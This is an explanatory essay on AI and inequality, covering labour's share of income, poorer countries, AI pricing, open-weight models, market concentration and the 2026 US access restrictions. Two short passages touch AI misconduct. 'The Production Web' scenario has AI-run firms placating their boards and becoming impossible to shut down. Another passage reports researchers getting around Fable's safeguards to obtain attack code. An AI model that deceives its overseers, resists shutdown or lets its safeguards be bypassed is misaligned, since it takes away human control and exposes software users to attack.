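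Ownership matters as much as wages. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) summarises economists' forecasts of AI's effects, including one in which the richest tenth of Americans hold 80% of the wealth, the most since 1939. Suppose that 100 people earn equal wages in the example and the richest ten own 80% of the capital throughout. The average income of the other 90 rises by 31%, from 0.69 to 0.90, but their share of all income falls from 62% to 27%, and anyone who owns no capital loses half their income.

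### Could the labour share really collapse?

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that AI will entrench inequality once AI and robots can do all the work. In the past, capital and labour made each other more productive. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, so as owners accumulated hammers, the return on each hammer fell and workers' wages rose.

Economists measure how easily capital can replace labour with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change their ratio of capital to labour when the relative price of the two changes by 1%. If capital began with 40% of income and capital per worker rose tenfold, capital's share would fall to about 6% with an elasticity of 0.5, but rise to about 68% with an elasticity of 2. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates which found that capital has not been a close substitute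 for labour in the United States. They think robots will change that, because robots that can work without people stay useful as their number grows.

Owners would then receive nearly all income, and ownership is very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, US income scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and holdings of public shares more than 0.9. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in housing, and a modest house in Kansas City would contribute nothing to an automated economy. Trammell and Patel also expect large fortunes to compound faster than small ones.

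Standard theory supports this view of the endpoint. According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, labour's share of income falls towards zero in every canonical model of automation if automation goes far enough. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) explain in *Discussion* that in a model by Pascual Restrepo, growth comes to depend on computing resources instead of human labour.

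The economist Brian Albrecht argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that labour's share of income can approach zero only if machines replace people perfectly at everything, or if capital grows without limit. For capital to grow without limit, each additional machine must earn enough to cover its loss of value and pay savers the 3–5% a year they want. That may not hold, because land or energy could run short, and fast progress makes last year's chips obsolete, which raises the cost of owning them. Capital's share might therefore settle at 50%, 60% or 70%.

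That is a good objection to the idea that labour's share will fall to zero, but the platform scenario does not require it to fall that far. In the table, when capital's share is 70%, wages are slightly below their starting level and capital income has more than tripled.

Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, gave a different reply in a 2026 interview with Patel. Imas thinks people may keep paying for human involvement, such as a doctor who explains a diagnosis that software made. In an experiment by Imas and colleagues, buyers valued a one-off art print much more if a person had made it. When the researchers said there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell sharply, but the price of the AI-made print did not change.

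Trammell answered that a Mongolian economist in 1400 might have expected people to eventually have enough horses and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy. Patel added that an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had since come out. People were evidently still finding new uses for compute. Imas conceded that nobody has the data on consumer demand needed to settle the question.

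### Countries that sell labour

Korinek and Stiglitz worry most about countries that own little capital and export what low-paid workers produce, such as clothing. If machines can make the clothing, its price falls and the whole country can become poorer.

The earlier table can represent the world economy. A country that supplies a tenth of the world's labour and owns no capital would see its income fall from 6 to 3, while the rest of the world's income rose from 94 to 297. To avoid losing, the country would need capital per worker of at least 13% of the world average. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that China has changed enough to be among the winners, while a country whose people already live near subsistence could fall below it. Oil exporters could also lose if AI helps the world use less oil.

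Trammell and Patel expect the same forces to slow or end poor countries' catch-up with rich ones. For about 75 years the poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than the richest, because imported equipment and methods made their workers much more productive. If a factory needs no workers, low wages are no reason to build it in a poor country. Natural resources are a weak substitute, since they earn only about 5% of the world's income and foreigners own many of those in poor countries.

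This is the strongest argument that AI could reverse the fall in between-country inequality, but it is still a forecast. AI could also make workers in poor countries more productive. Imas pointed out that mobile banking is more common in Nigeria than in Germany, and thought AI might let poor countries skip stages of development in the same way. Trammell would have poor countries both invest in the AI economy and retrain their workers, but put investment first, because even a small stake in AI could matter a great deal.

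### Would the owners stay in control?

People who make these arguments disagree about who will gain the power that most people lose. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects a human elite to hold it. Carvalho retells a cartoon in which a superintelligent yogurt takes over the United States, and proposes that the yogurt stands for the AI's future owners. Throughout history, the rich have needed workers. Once they don't, Carvalho argues, they will have no reason to support public education or a basic income. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but terrible.

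Kulveit and colleagues think the owners could lose control as well. AI systems may make too many decisions, too quickly, for anyone to oversee, and a firm that waits for human approval will lose business to one that does not.

Critch and Russell describe how this might end in a story called "The Production Web". Companies buy software that advises managers, and it soon replaces most of them, including some chief executives. Goods become cheaper, life improves in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay. The automated companies prefer to trade with each other because they respond faster than people can. Eventually builders, freight companies, utilities and factories form a loop that can meet its own needs without human input.

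The companies pursue a mixture of profit, size and status that their software learned by imitating human executives. Their own boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely placating them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are doing harm, people rely on them for basic necessities and cannot safely shut them down, so the companies go on using up farmland and drinking water.

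Which of these outcomes happens depends largely on whether owners can get AI systems to report honestly and follow instructions. If they can, Carvalho's elite is more likely than the Production Web, though owners who stop to read the reports might still lose out to competitors. The Production Web ends in catastrophe, so it goes beyond the platform scenario. But for years the two could look the same, with cheap goods, rising living standards and fewer people whose work anyone needs.

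### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* portrays the public as far too passive. Each feedback loop in its argument makes matters worse, and none sets off a reaction that slows AI down. In its account, the technology also seems to spread in much the same way everywhere, although the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions.

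People will probably resist, as they have before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike, partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. People might even redirect AI before it becomes very powerful, because they expect it to become so, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

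The criticism is partly right. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to turn policy and public opinion in favour of replacing people, and that automated security forces could make protest ineffective. But they say little about what organised opponents might achieve before then. However, Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so workers would have to act early. In *The Intelligence Curse*, an earlier solo essay, Drago expected the outcome to be fixed within one to five years of AI becoming better and cheaper than people at most work.

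Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even if labour lost its value. Governments could tax the rich more heavily because they would no longer need to reward hard work. Citizens might also keep some power because they could still do a lot of damage.

Resistance in rich countries would do less for people elsewhere. A garment worker in Dhaka cannot vote in American elections or strike at an automated factory in Texas. If the European Union protected its own workers and the United States did not, the worker in Dhaka could still lose their job making clothes for export. The different national paths Jedlička describes make a single global outcome less likely, but some of them could widen inequality between countries.

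Jedlička does not claim to predict which path the world will take, and accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it. Failed uprisings could also strengthen the existing order.

### Jobs and wages so far

There is little sign yet that employers have stopped needing people. Imas told Patel in 2026 that the US employment rate for people of prime working age was the highest on record apart from the peak in 2000. Economists disagree about whether labour's share of income has fallen over the past few decades. Korinek and Stiglitz thought in 2021 that it had, but attributed much of the American decline to weaker unions and changes in labour law. Imas cited research that finds no fall when the accounting rules stay the same.

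This is good evidence against the claim that mass replacement is already under way. It is weaker evidence about the next decade, since the argument is compatible with wages rising first and AI systems are improving quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says that tests of realistic professional work support people who expect AI to take over white-collar jobs. One of them, OpenAI's GDPval, covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. But jobs involve more than a set of separate tasks, and a firm may need a person for the rest.

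The labour share of income may be a better early warning than the number of jobs. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) calls a fall in that share the surefire sign that firms are adopting AI agents. Drago and Laine would also watch where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 75% in Saudi Arabia. If corporate taxes from AI came to supply a similar share of revenue to Saudi oil, governments would have much less financial reason to invest in workers.

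Economists take the possibility seriously but disagree about what will happen. In July 2026, Axios reported that more than 200 people, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed an AI statement called "We Must Act Now" when it came out. In the forecasts that Marginal Revolution summarised, disagreement about how capable AI will become explained only 5.2% of the variation. Most of the disagreement was about what capable AI would do to the economy.

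Workers could also lose a great deal without becoming unemployed. Between 1920 and 1940, American telephone companies gradually replaced their operators with automatic exchanges. Most of the operators found other work, but at lower pay. Imas fears a similar slow decline more than a sudden one, because a quick rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points would be a national emergency and governments would respond. If people instead moved slowly into worse-paid jobs, the employment rate would hardly change.

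## The view that competition, low prices and public institutions will spread the gains

A telephone operator who moved to a worse-paid job in the 1930s could still have been better off if the things they bought had become much cheaper. People who are hopeful about AI expect it to lower the price of services that most people in the world can rarely afford, such as a private tutor or a specialist's opinion. They accept that a few companies build the best models, but doubt that those companies can keep most of the value.

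Some who hold this view expect rival firms to undercut each other, so that most of the benefit ends up with users. Others, including the World Bank, think a cheap model does little for a clinic without reliable electricity. They expect the gains to go where governments have built the power lines, schools and public services that make AI useful.

### How much of an innovation's value the innovator keeps

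In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations, based on data from nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001. Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices. Innovators captured about 7% of the benefit at first, but this share fell by about 20% a year, to 2.3% after five years and below 1% after ten.

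If AI follows the same pattern, even enormous profits for AI companies will be small beside everyone else's gains. An invention that added $10 trillion to the world's income would earn its inventors about $220 billion.

But the estimate is an average over half a century of innovations, and few of the firms behind them had a billion daily users to protect their position. It also doesn't show how the customers' 98% is divided among them, and most of it could go to a platform's top users. If the AI Now Institute is right about who gains from cheap models, fierce competition among developers could leave platform owners better off.

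### How fast AI is getting cheaper

The price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen very fast. The research group Epoch AI tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, reports that the cost fell by about 47% a quarter from 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, point out that a $50,000 car whose price fell that fast would cost $296 after two years. They estimate that the price of AI is falling four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing did and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries.

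In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated a slower decline, with the price of a given score falling five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the price per token (the small chunks of text by which AI firms charge) by the number of tokens a model used. The number of tokens matters because newer models often write out long chains of reasoning, so a model with cheaper tokens can still cost more per answer.

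Businesses have seen a smaller fall in what they pay. Data from the payments company Ramp, reported in Roytburg (2026), *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, show that the effective price of their tokens dropped by 41% between March and September 2026, which would be roughly a threefold fall over a full year. The fall is probably smaller partly because many firms switch to a better model when the old one gets cheap. Token prices were still falling quickly in October. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, treated this as a possible warning about demand for AI, but the lower prices that worry investors benefit customers.

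At least one of the large price cuts looks like a direct response to a rival. In June 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model for cheaper uses, at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Five weeks later it cut both prices by 80%. Woolf (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that without the cut, Luna would have offered worse value than V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

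Still, competition explains only part of the fall in prices. Anyone with enough chips can sell access to an open-weight model, so its sellers cannot charge much more than their costs. Gundlach and colleagues therefore used open-weight prices to separate the effect of falling costs from that of shrinking profit margins. Better algorithms alone cut prices about threefold a year, more than either cheaper hardware or stronger competition did. But competition may matter more than this breakdown suggests, because a monopolist would have much less reason to pass on savings from lower costs.

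### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models also limit what the leading companies can charge, because a customer who finds the best model too expensive can use a slightly older equivalent at close to cost. How much this limits prices depends on how much older the equivalent is.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones, on average, between January and May 2026. It counted an open model as caught up once the closed model was no longer significantly better. If the open model had to score higher, the lag was six months. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

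By most other measures, open-weight models lag the frontier by longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results for cybersecurity and for a visual reasoning test using photos of half-built IKEA furniture. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has also compared models' cyber abilities. *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

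| Measure | Source | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, January–May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Cybersecurity, August 2026 | UK AI Security Institute, in Semafor | 4–7 months |
| Visual reasoning, September 2026 | Epoch AI | About 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |
| Nine public tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
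| Eight private tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |

The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can tune a model to do well on questions they have seen. The true lag may be even longer, because leading companies don't release some of their strongest models. But even ten months is short compared with earlier technologies. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched frontier models within a year.

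### Cheap old models and expensive new ones

These figures are compatible with a lasting gap at the frontier. When the price of reaching a given score falls, last year's best model gets cheaper, but this year's best model may cost more than last year's did when it was new. Gundlach and colleagues found that while the price of a given score fell, the cost of running the leading models on the same tests rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because the models were bigger and did more reasoning per answer. On one science test, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending.

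Suppose the price of any given level of capability falls tenfold a year, while the cost of using the newest model triples. A task that costs $1 on the best model today would then cost:

| | On today's best model | On next year's best | On the best in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $1 | – | – |
| In one year | $0.10 | $3 | – |
| In two years | $0.01 | $0.30 | $9 |

Everything in the table gets cheaper once it exists, and a customer who can spend $1 per task gets a far better service each year. But that customer, who starts level with the richest users, is about eight months behind them after two years and a year behind after three. These figures assume the most favourable rates in Gundlach and colleagues' ranges. With the least favourable rates, the customer would be about 15 months behind after two years.

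A response published by Epoch AI argues that the high cost of running new capabilities may not be much of a burden for long, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls so quickly. This is true of each capability taken separately, but a customer on a fixed budget can still spend every year waiting for a newer one to become affordable.

OpenAI's prices in the summer of 2026 followed this pattern. Woolf records that GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger model OpenAI announced with Luna, cost the same per token as its predecessor. Sol was five times as expensive as Luna at launch and 25 times as expensive after OpenAI cut Luna's price. We would expect this if competition is strongest where open-weight models are good enough to compete. In Gundlach and colleagues' comparison, most of the best-value options at low and middle prices were open-weight models, while most of those at the top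 were closed.

A lag of only a few months can also mean a sizeable gap in capability. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on an index of general capability, matching a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier (yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*). The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

The market argument is therefore strongest where people are not competing or bargaining with each other. For example, a student using AI to learn fractions loses nothing when a bank buys a more powerful model.

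### What cheap AI needs around it

Low prices also don't help people who cannot get online. About 2.2 billion people are offline, according to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026). In rural sub-Saharan Africa, 32% of schools lack regular electricity and 68% lack a consistent internet connection. In the region as a whole, 89% of ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text.

Those last figures come from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, the fullest statement of the hopeful view for poorer countries. The World Bank calls the things that make AI useful "complements". Some, such as power, fibre-optic cable and literacy, are decades old, and others, such as digital records in local languages, are newer. In Mali, a more reliable mobile app more than doubled the chance that community health workers completed their minimum number of home visits. The staff and the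 app were already there, and better infrastructure made both more useful.

The World Bank sees reasons for both hope and urgency in the history of technology. Steam engines took about 80 years to spread from rich countries to poorer ones, electricity 40 and computers and the internet 20, whereas people in middle-income countries were using ChatGPT in large numbers within months. But countries that adopt a technology late can fall far behind. Britain was about four times as rich per person as India at the start of the Industrial Revolution and ten times as rich by the end of the twentieth century.

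The World Bank recommends that countries adopt AI, then adapt it and only later advance it:

- **Adopt** means using existing tools, such as a chatbot that helps a shopkeeper write advertisements.
- **Adapt** means changing those tools to suit local languages, laws and working conditions, often by building on an open-weight model.
- **Advance** means building frontier models and the infrastructure behind them.

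Five American companies plan to spend about $775 billion on capital projects in 2026, more than the annual output of Argentina, and few countries could afford to match that. But the World Bank expects most of the benefit to come from adapting AI tools to local conditions, because imported tools often fail in new settings. For example, an AI tool in Nigeria recommended too many laboratory tests because its training data came from rich countries. Another tool, which screens for diabetic eye disease, rejected more than 20% of the images nurses took because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images.

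### Small AI in the field

Adaptation often means what the World Bank calls small AI. The model may be small enough to run offline on a phone, or it may do only one narrow job, such as recognising a diseased leaf. A large model in a data centre can also count if people can reach it by voice call or text message from a basic phone.

Rori, a mathematics tutor in Ghana, works by text message on basic phones and weak networks. Students who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly an extra year of learning, at a cost of about $5 each. A month of ChatGPT Plus costs four times as much. In Bangladesh, AI analysis of medical images let clinics screen nearly 40% more patients a day for diabetic eye disease. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts led some small farmers to spend up to a third more on their farms, while others cut back and saved as much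 as $560 net.

These results are impressive, but they are selected successes and measure different things. The Telangana figure is the top of a range. Screening more patients saves their sight only if someone can treat them. In Kenya, an assistant that gave business advice over WhatsApp helped only the small firms that were already doing well. The World Bank acknowledges that there are thousands of pilot projects and little firm evidence of benefits on a national scale. Only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of their care.

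Low cost makes the successes matter more. At $5 a student, a government could offer the tutor Rori to a million children for $5 million, though it might not work as well as it did in the trial. No poor country could hire a million private tutors. Rori doesn't require a frontier model, so its use could spread even if frontier models pull further ahead of the rest.

### Richer, but catching up more slowly

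The World Bank is less worried about mass unemployment in poorer countries than Korinek and Stiglitz were. It estimates that generative AI could automate about 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and assist workers in another 16.2%. In high-income countries, it could automate 14.2%. Most people in poorer countries farm, trade or do other manual work that a chatbot cannot take over. But the jobs at risk include the call-centre and office jobs that have helped India and the Philippines grow, and the World Bank accepts that smarter robots could make cheap labour less of an advantage in manufacturing.

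Countries with fewer jobs that AI can do also have less to gain from it. In the most optimistic scenario that the World Bank cites, AI raises potential growth in the 2020s from 4.1% to 4.9% a year in developing countries and from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced ones. Both groups grow faster, but the growth advantage that lets developing countries catch up shrinks from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. At those rates, their total output would take about 56 years to double relative to that of the advanced economies, compared with about 25 years without AI.

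The World Bank holds the hopeful view, but its own results suggest that AI would slow the fall in inequality between countries, even while leaving poorer countries better off. It attributes about two-thirds of the difference in productivity gains to faster adoption in advanced economies, and governments can influence how fast adoption happens. In announcing the report, the World Bank (2026) warned that AI could widen gaps between countries and concentrate market power "without deliberate action".

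On this view, some of what is needed is ordinary public investment in electricity, internet access and schools. Governments could also offer AI tools in local languages as a public service, buy from local developers, and sell computing time cheaply to small firms, as India does. Tax policy could also help. American businesses pay less than 5% in tax on automation equipment and software, but over the past four decades they have paid an average of 25% in payroll and income taxes to have people do the same tasks. The World Bank advises developing countries not to copy this incentive to replace workers.

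Low-income countries have the most to gain from AI but have prepared the least for it. More than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy by June 2026, but Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries to have done so.

### If organisations set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also think institutions will decide much of what AI does to society. They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the technology will. Two of them had developed this idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which counted even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

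Medicine is the main example Kapoor and colleagues use. Some enthusiasts predict that superintelligent AI will quickly cure nearly all diseases. Sceptics reply that clinical trials take years however fast AI discovers drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are a bottleneck but want to work on removing it, for instance by asking what prevents more testing by computer simulation and how regulators might change. They think existing institutions provide stability but also need serious reform. They criticise bans on AI legal advice, which protect lawyers' customers from bad advice but can also keep cheap advice from people who could never afford a lawyer.

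If organisations take years to adapt to AI, a lead of a few months in AI models is worth less than it seems. Suppose one hospital gets the newest model and takes three years to reorganise its work around it. A second hospital starts four months later with an open-weight equivalent, but needs only two years. The second hospital finishes eight months before the first.

The same reasoning is less reassuring for countries with weak institutions. A well-run hospital in Singapore can probably reorganise faster than an underfunded one in Malawi, even if both use the same free model. Slow organisational change would then protect against inequality caused by better models, but let differences in management widen it.

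A lead of a few months could also become much more valuable if AI learned to do AI research, because the leader could use its models to improve the next ones. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and plan to test for it regularly. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers by leading AI agents. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

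### Can a country depend on foreign AI safely?

Cheap access to AI does not give a country control over it. A ministry may run its courts or clinics cheaply on a foreign model, then find that the supplier has raised the price, dropped support for the local language or obeyed an order from its own government to cut off foreigners. Such orders are possible, as the US government showed when it restricted Mythos 5 to trusted American organisations. The World Bank recognises the danger. Even a free open-weight model needs chips to run on, and the United States and China control most of the important chips, data centres and cloud services.

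Its answer is to buy from several countries and make sure the parts are interchangeable, so that a government can replace one supplier without rebuilding the whole system. The World Bank's models for this are India's UPI and Brazil's Pix, payment networks that many banks and apps can join on equal terms.

The economic logic is sound, because lower switching costs limit what a supplier can charge. Suppose a ministry pays for an AI service that rivals would provide for $1 million a year, and switching would cost it $600,000. Over a three-year contract, its current supplier could charge up to $1.2 million a year before the ministry would save money by leaving. If common standards cut the switching cost to $60,000, that limit would fall to $1.02 million a year.

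India and Brazil run the core of their payment networks at home and private companies connect to it, but with AI the core is usually foreign. Being able to switch between three chatbots offers little protection if all three run on chips that one government can refuse to export. The World Bank concedes that AI products from different countries may not work well together and may come with conflicting regulations. Poorer countries might have to choose between an American system and a Chinese one.

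The World Bank still advises countries against building everything at home, because it would be extremely expensive, a national data centre would still need imported chips, and each country would lose the savings that come from producing for a world market. The Bank prefers that countries combine open-weight models with computing centres shared with neighbours, as African Union members have begun to do.

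Open-weight models give the best protection in this plan, because nobody can recall a model that a government has already downloaded. The downloaded model would slowly fall behind newer ones, but the courts and clinics that rely on it could keep working. The plan assumes that developers will keep releasing good open models, but the share of notable new models that are open has been falling since 2020. Security fears could speed the decline. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

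## How few firms control the strongest AI, and who may use it

How concentrated the AI industry looks depends on which part of it we measure. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and very few companies can make the chips that AI models run on. Open-weight models are free to download, but they still need those chips. Chatbot users, however, have several excellent options and can switch between them the same day.

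### Market shares from chips to chatbots

The estimates in the table come from the research firms TrendForce (chip manufacture), Synergy Research Group (cloud) and Similarweb (consumer assistants), as well as Epoch AI (chip design) and Menlo Ventures (business sales), which is an investor in Anthropic. They date from mid-2025 to January 2026, and the last two rows can change a lot in a year.

| Market | What the share measures | Largest firms |
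|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture | Revenue from making chips that other firms design | TSMC about 70% |
| AI chip design | Total computing power of AI chips | Nvidia more than 60%; Google and Amazon much of the rest |
| Cloud | Worldwide spending on rented computing | Amazon 30%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% |
| Consumer assistants | Visits to chatbot websites | ChatGPT about 65%, Google's Gemini about 21% |
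| Business sales | Companies' spending on access to language models | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% |

TSMC's share understates its importance to AI, because the Taiwanese company makes the leading chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It had more rivals at the cutting edge before a leading factory cost tens of billions of dollars. Samsung and Intel are still trying to keep up.

Chip design has become more competitive because Google and Amazon now design AI chips and rent them out. But these new competitors were already two of the three largest cloud companies, and the same three have led the cloud market for years. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of British spending on basic cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year.

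Most of this computing power is in the United States and China. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of AI supercomputers found about 75% of their performance in the United States, 15% in China and 10% in all other countries. These shares are rough because the survey covered perhaps 10–20% of the world's total. Companies owned about 80% of the computing power in the survey, up from 40% in 2019, when universities and governments still had a large share.

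Among consumer assistants, ChatGPT's share of website visits fell from about 87% to 65% in a year, while Gemini's rose from about 6%. These figures leave out phone apps and assistants inside other products, such as Meta's in WhatsApp. Business customers have switched providers even faster. In 2023, OpenAI received half of their spending, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%. Two years later Anthropic led, but the market had become more concentrated, with the three firms' combined share up from 69% to 88%.

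Test scores are a better guide than sales to which firms have the strongest models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page from November 2026, compares the firm's public model, Claude Fable 5.2, with two rivals. On a coding test, Fable scored 49%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 43% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41%. Gemini beat Fable on business workflows, by 54% to 51%. Fable had a much larger lead on the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance work, where it scored 41% to Astra's 21%. Anthropic chose the tests, but even in its own comparison the three firms are fairly close on most of them. OpenAI's GPT-4 had no clear equal for about a year from 2023, so the number of strong rivals at the frontier has grown.

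The best support for the first view, that platforms will favour their top users, therefore comes from chips and cloud computing, and the best support for the hopeful view from the models themselves.

### Why so few firms build the best models

The standard economic explanation comes from Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. They argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, which means that one firm could supply it more cheaply than two. Developing a model is a huge fixed cost, and copying the finished model costs almost nothing. If F is what a firm spends each year on developing models, n is its number of users and c is the cost of serving each of them, then:

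cost per user = F/n + c

If the fixed cost F is $10 billion and the cost per user c is $20, a firm with a billion users spends $30 on each, and a firm with 100 million spends $120. The smaller firm has to charge more or find investors to cover the difference. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition behind the frontier, where development is much cheaper, and the price cuts on older and smaller models fit that prediction well.

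The prediction of a natural monopoly at the frontier has done less well so far, since at least three strong firms compete there, probably because the market has grown quickly enough to pay for them all. Suppose customers bring in $60 billion a year beyond the cost of serving them, and each firm must spend $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market could then support six firms. If that cost tripled and revenue did not grow, it could support only two. A natural monopoly may still emerge, depending on whether development costs grow faster than sales.

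A chip shortage makes it hard for a newcomer to train a strong model, but it also limits the leading firm. Running a model takes chips and is much more expensive than copying it, so the leader can't serve everyone who wants its product, and some customers go to rivals. A glut of chips would help newcomers, but it would also let the leader supply the whole market.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that scale doesn't protect AI firms from competition for long. It says DeepSeek proved that a disciplined team could match frontier results cheaply, and that value now comes from combining models with private data, agents and customers' trust. Its claim that the era of the large general model is over goes too far, because the newest closed models are still much better than the open ones. Even if the paper is right, Microsoft, Google and Amazon are among the firms with the most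 private data and the most established customers. Control might then shift from the models to the systems around them and remain at least as concentrated.

### Partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers

The cloud companies also invest in the firms that rent their chips. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on three partnerships, Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion. In return, they received rights including shares of revenue and access to confidential technical information, and the developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' clouds. The staff worried that these terms would make it expensive for developers to switch cloud providers and would give the investors information that competitors lacked.

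The same deals also created competition. Anthropic could hardly have afforded to challenge OpenAI without money and chips from Amazon and Google. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that the company now sells Fable directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google can therefore earn money from a customer who prefers Claude to Gemini. These partnerships seem to have increased the number of strong model developers while making each more dependent on the same three cloud companies.

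Vipra and Korinek wanted competition authorities to stop a monopoly in AI models from spreading to the products that depend on them. The authorities have mostly worked on a related problem, that of firms using their existing hold on customers to promote their own AI. In September 2025 the judge in the Google search case banned exclusive deals to distribute the search engine or Gemini. Meta changed WhatsApp's rules to shut out other companies' general-purpose chatbots from January 2026. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the change, and the European Commission opened its own investigation.

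These cases could help keep consumer assistants competitive, at least where the rulings apply. They don't address chips, where concentration is greatest, and a ruling could not create a second TSMC.

### The access restrictions of June and July 2026

Three strong developers are of little use to customers whom none of them is allowed to serve, as people outside the United States briefly discovered in the summer of 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that blocked many requests about cybersecurity and biology. The same day, it released Mythos 5 to a small number of organisations that defend software.

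On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

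The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order did not deny foreigners that ability. However, the government may have had other reasons. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* mentions concerns that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

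Access returned in stages:

- **26 June:** The Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, as Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Fable stayed off. On the same day, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to only about 20 companies.
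- **30 June:** The department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models.
- **1 July:** Fable returned worldwide, after 19 days. Mythos was still available only to a set of American organisations.
- **9 July:** OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly, 13 days after the limited preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without a formal order, and accounts differ on how much choice it had. OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were taking part. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had to approve each customer, which OpenAI had not expected. The company complied but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

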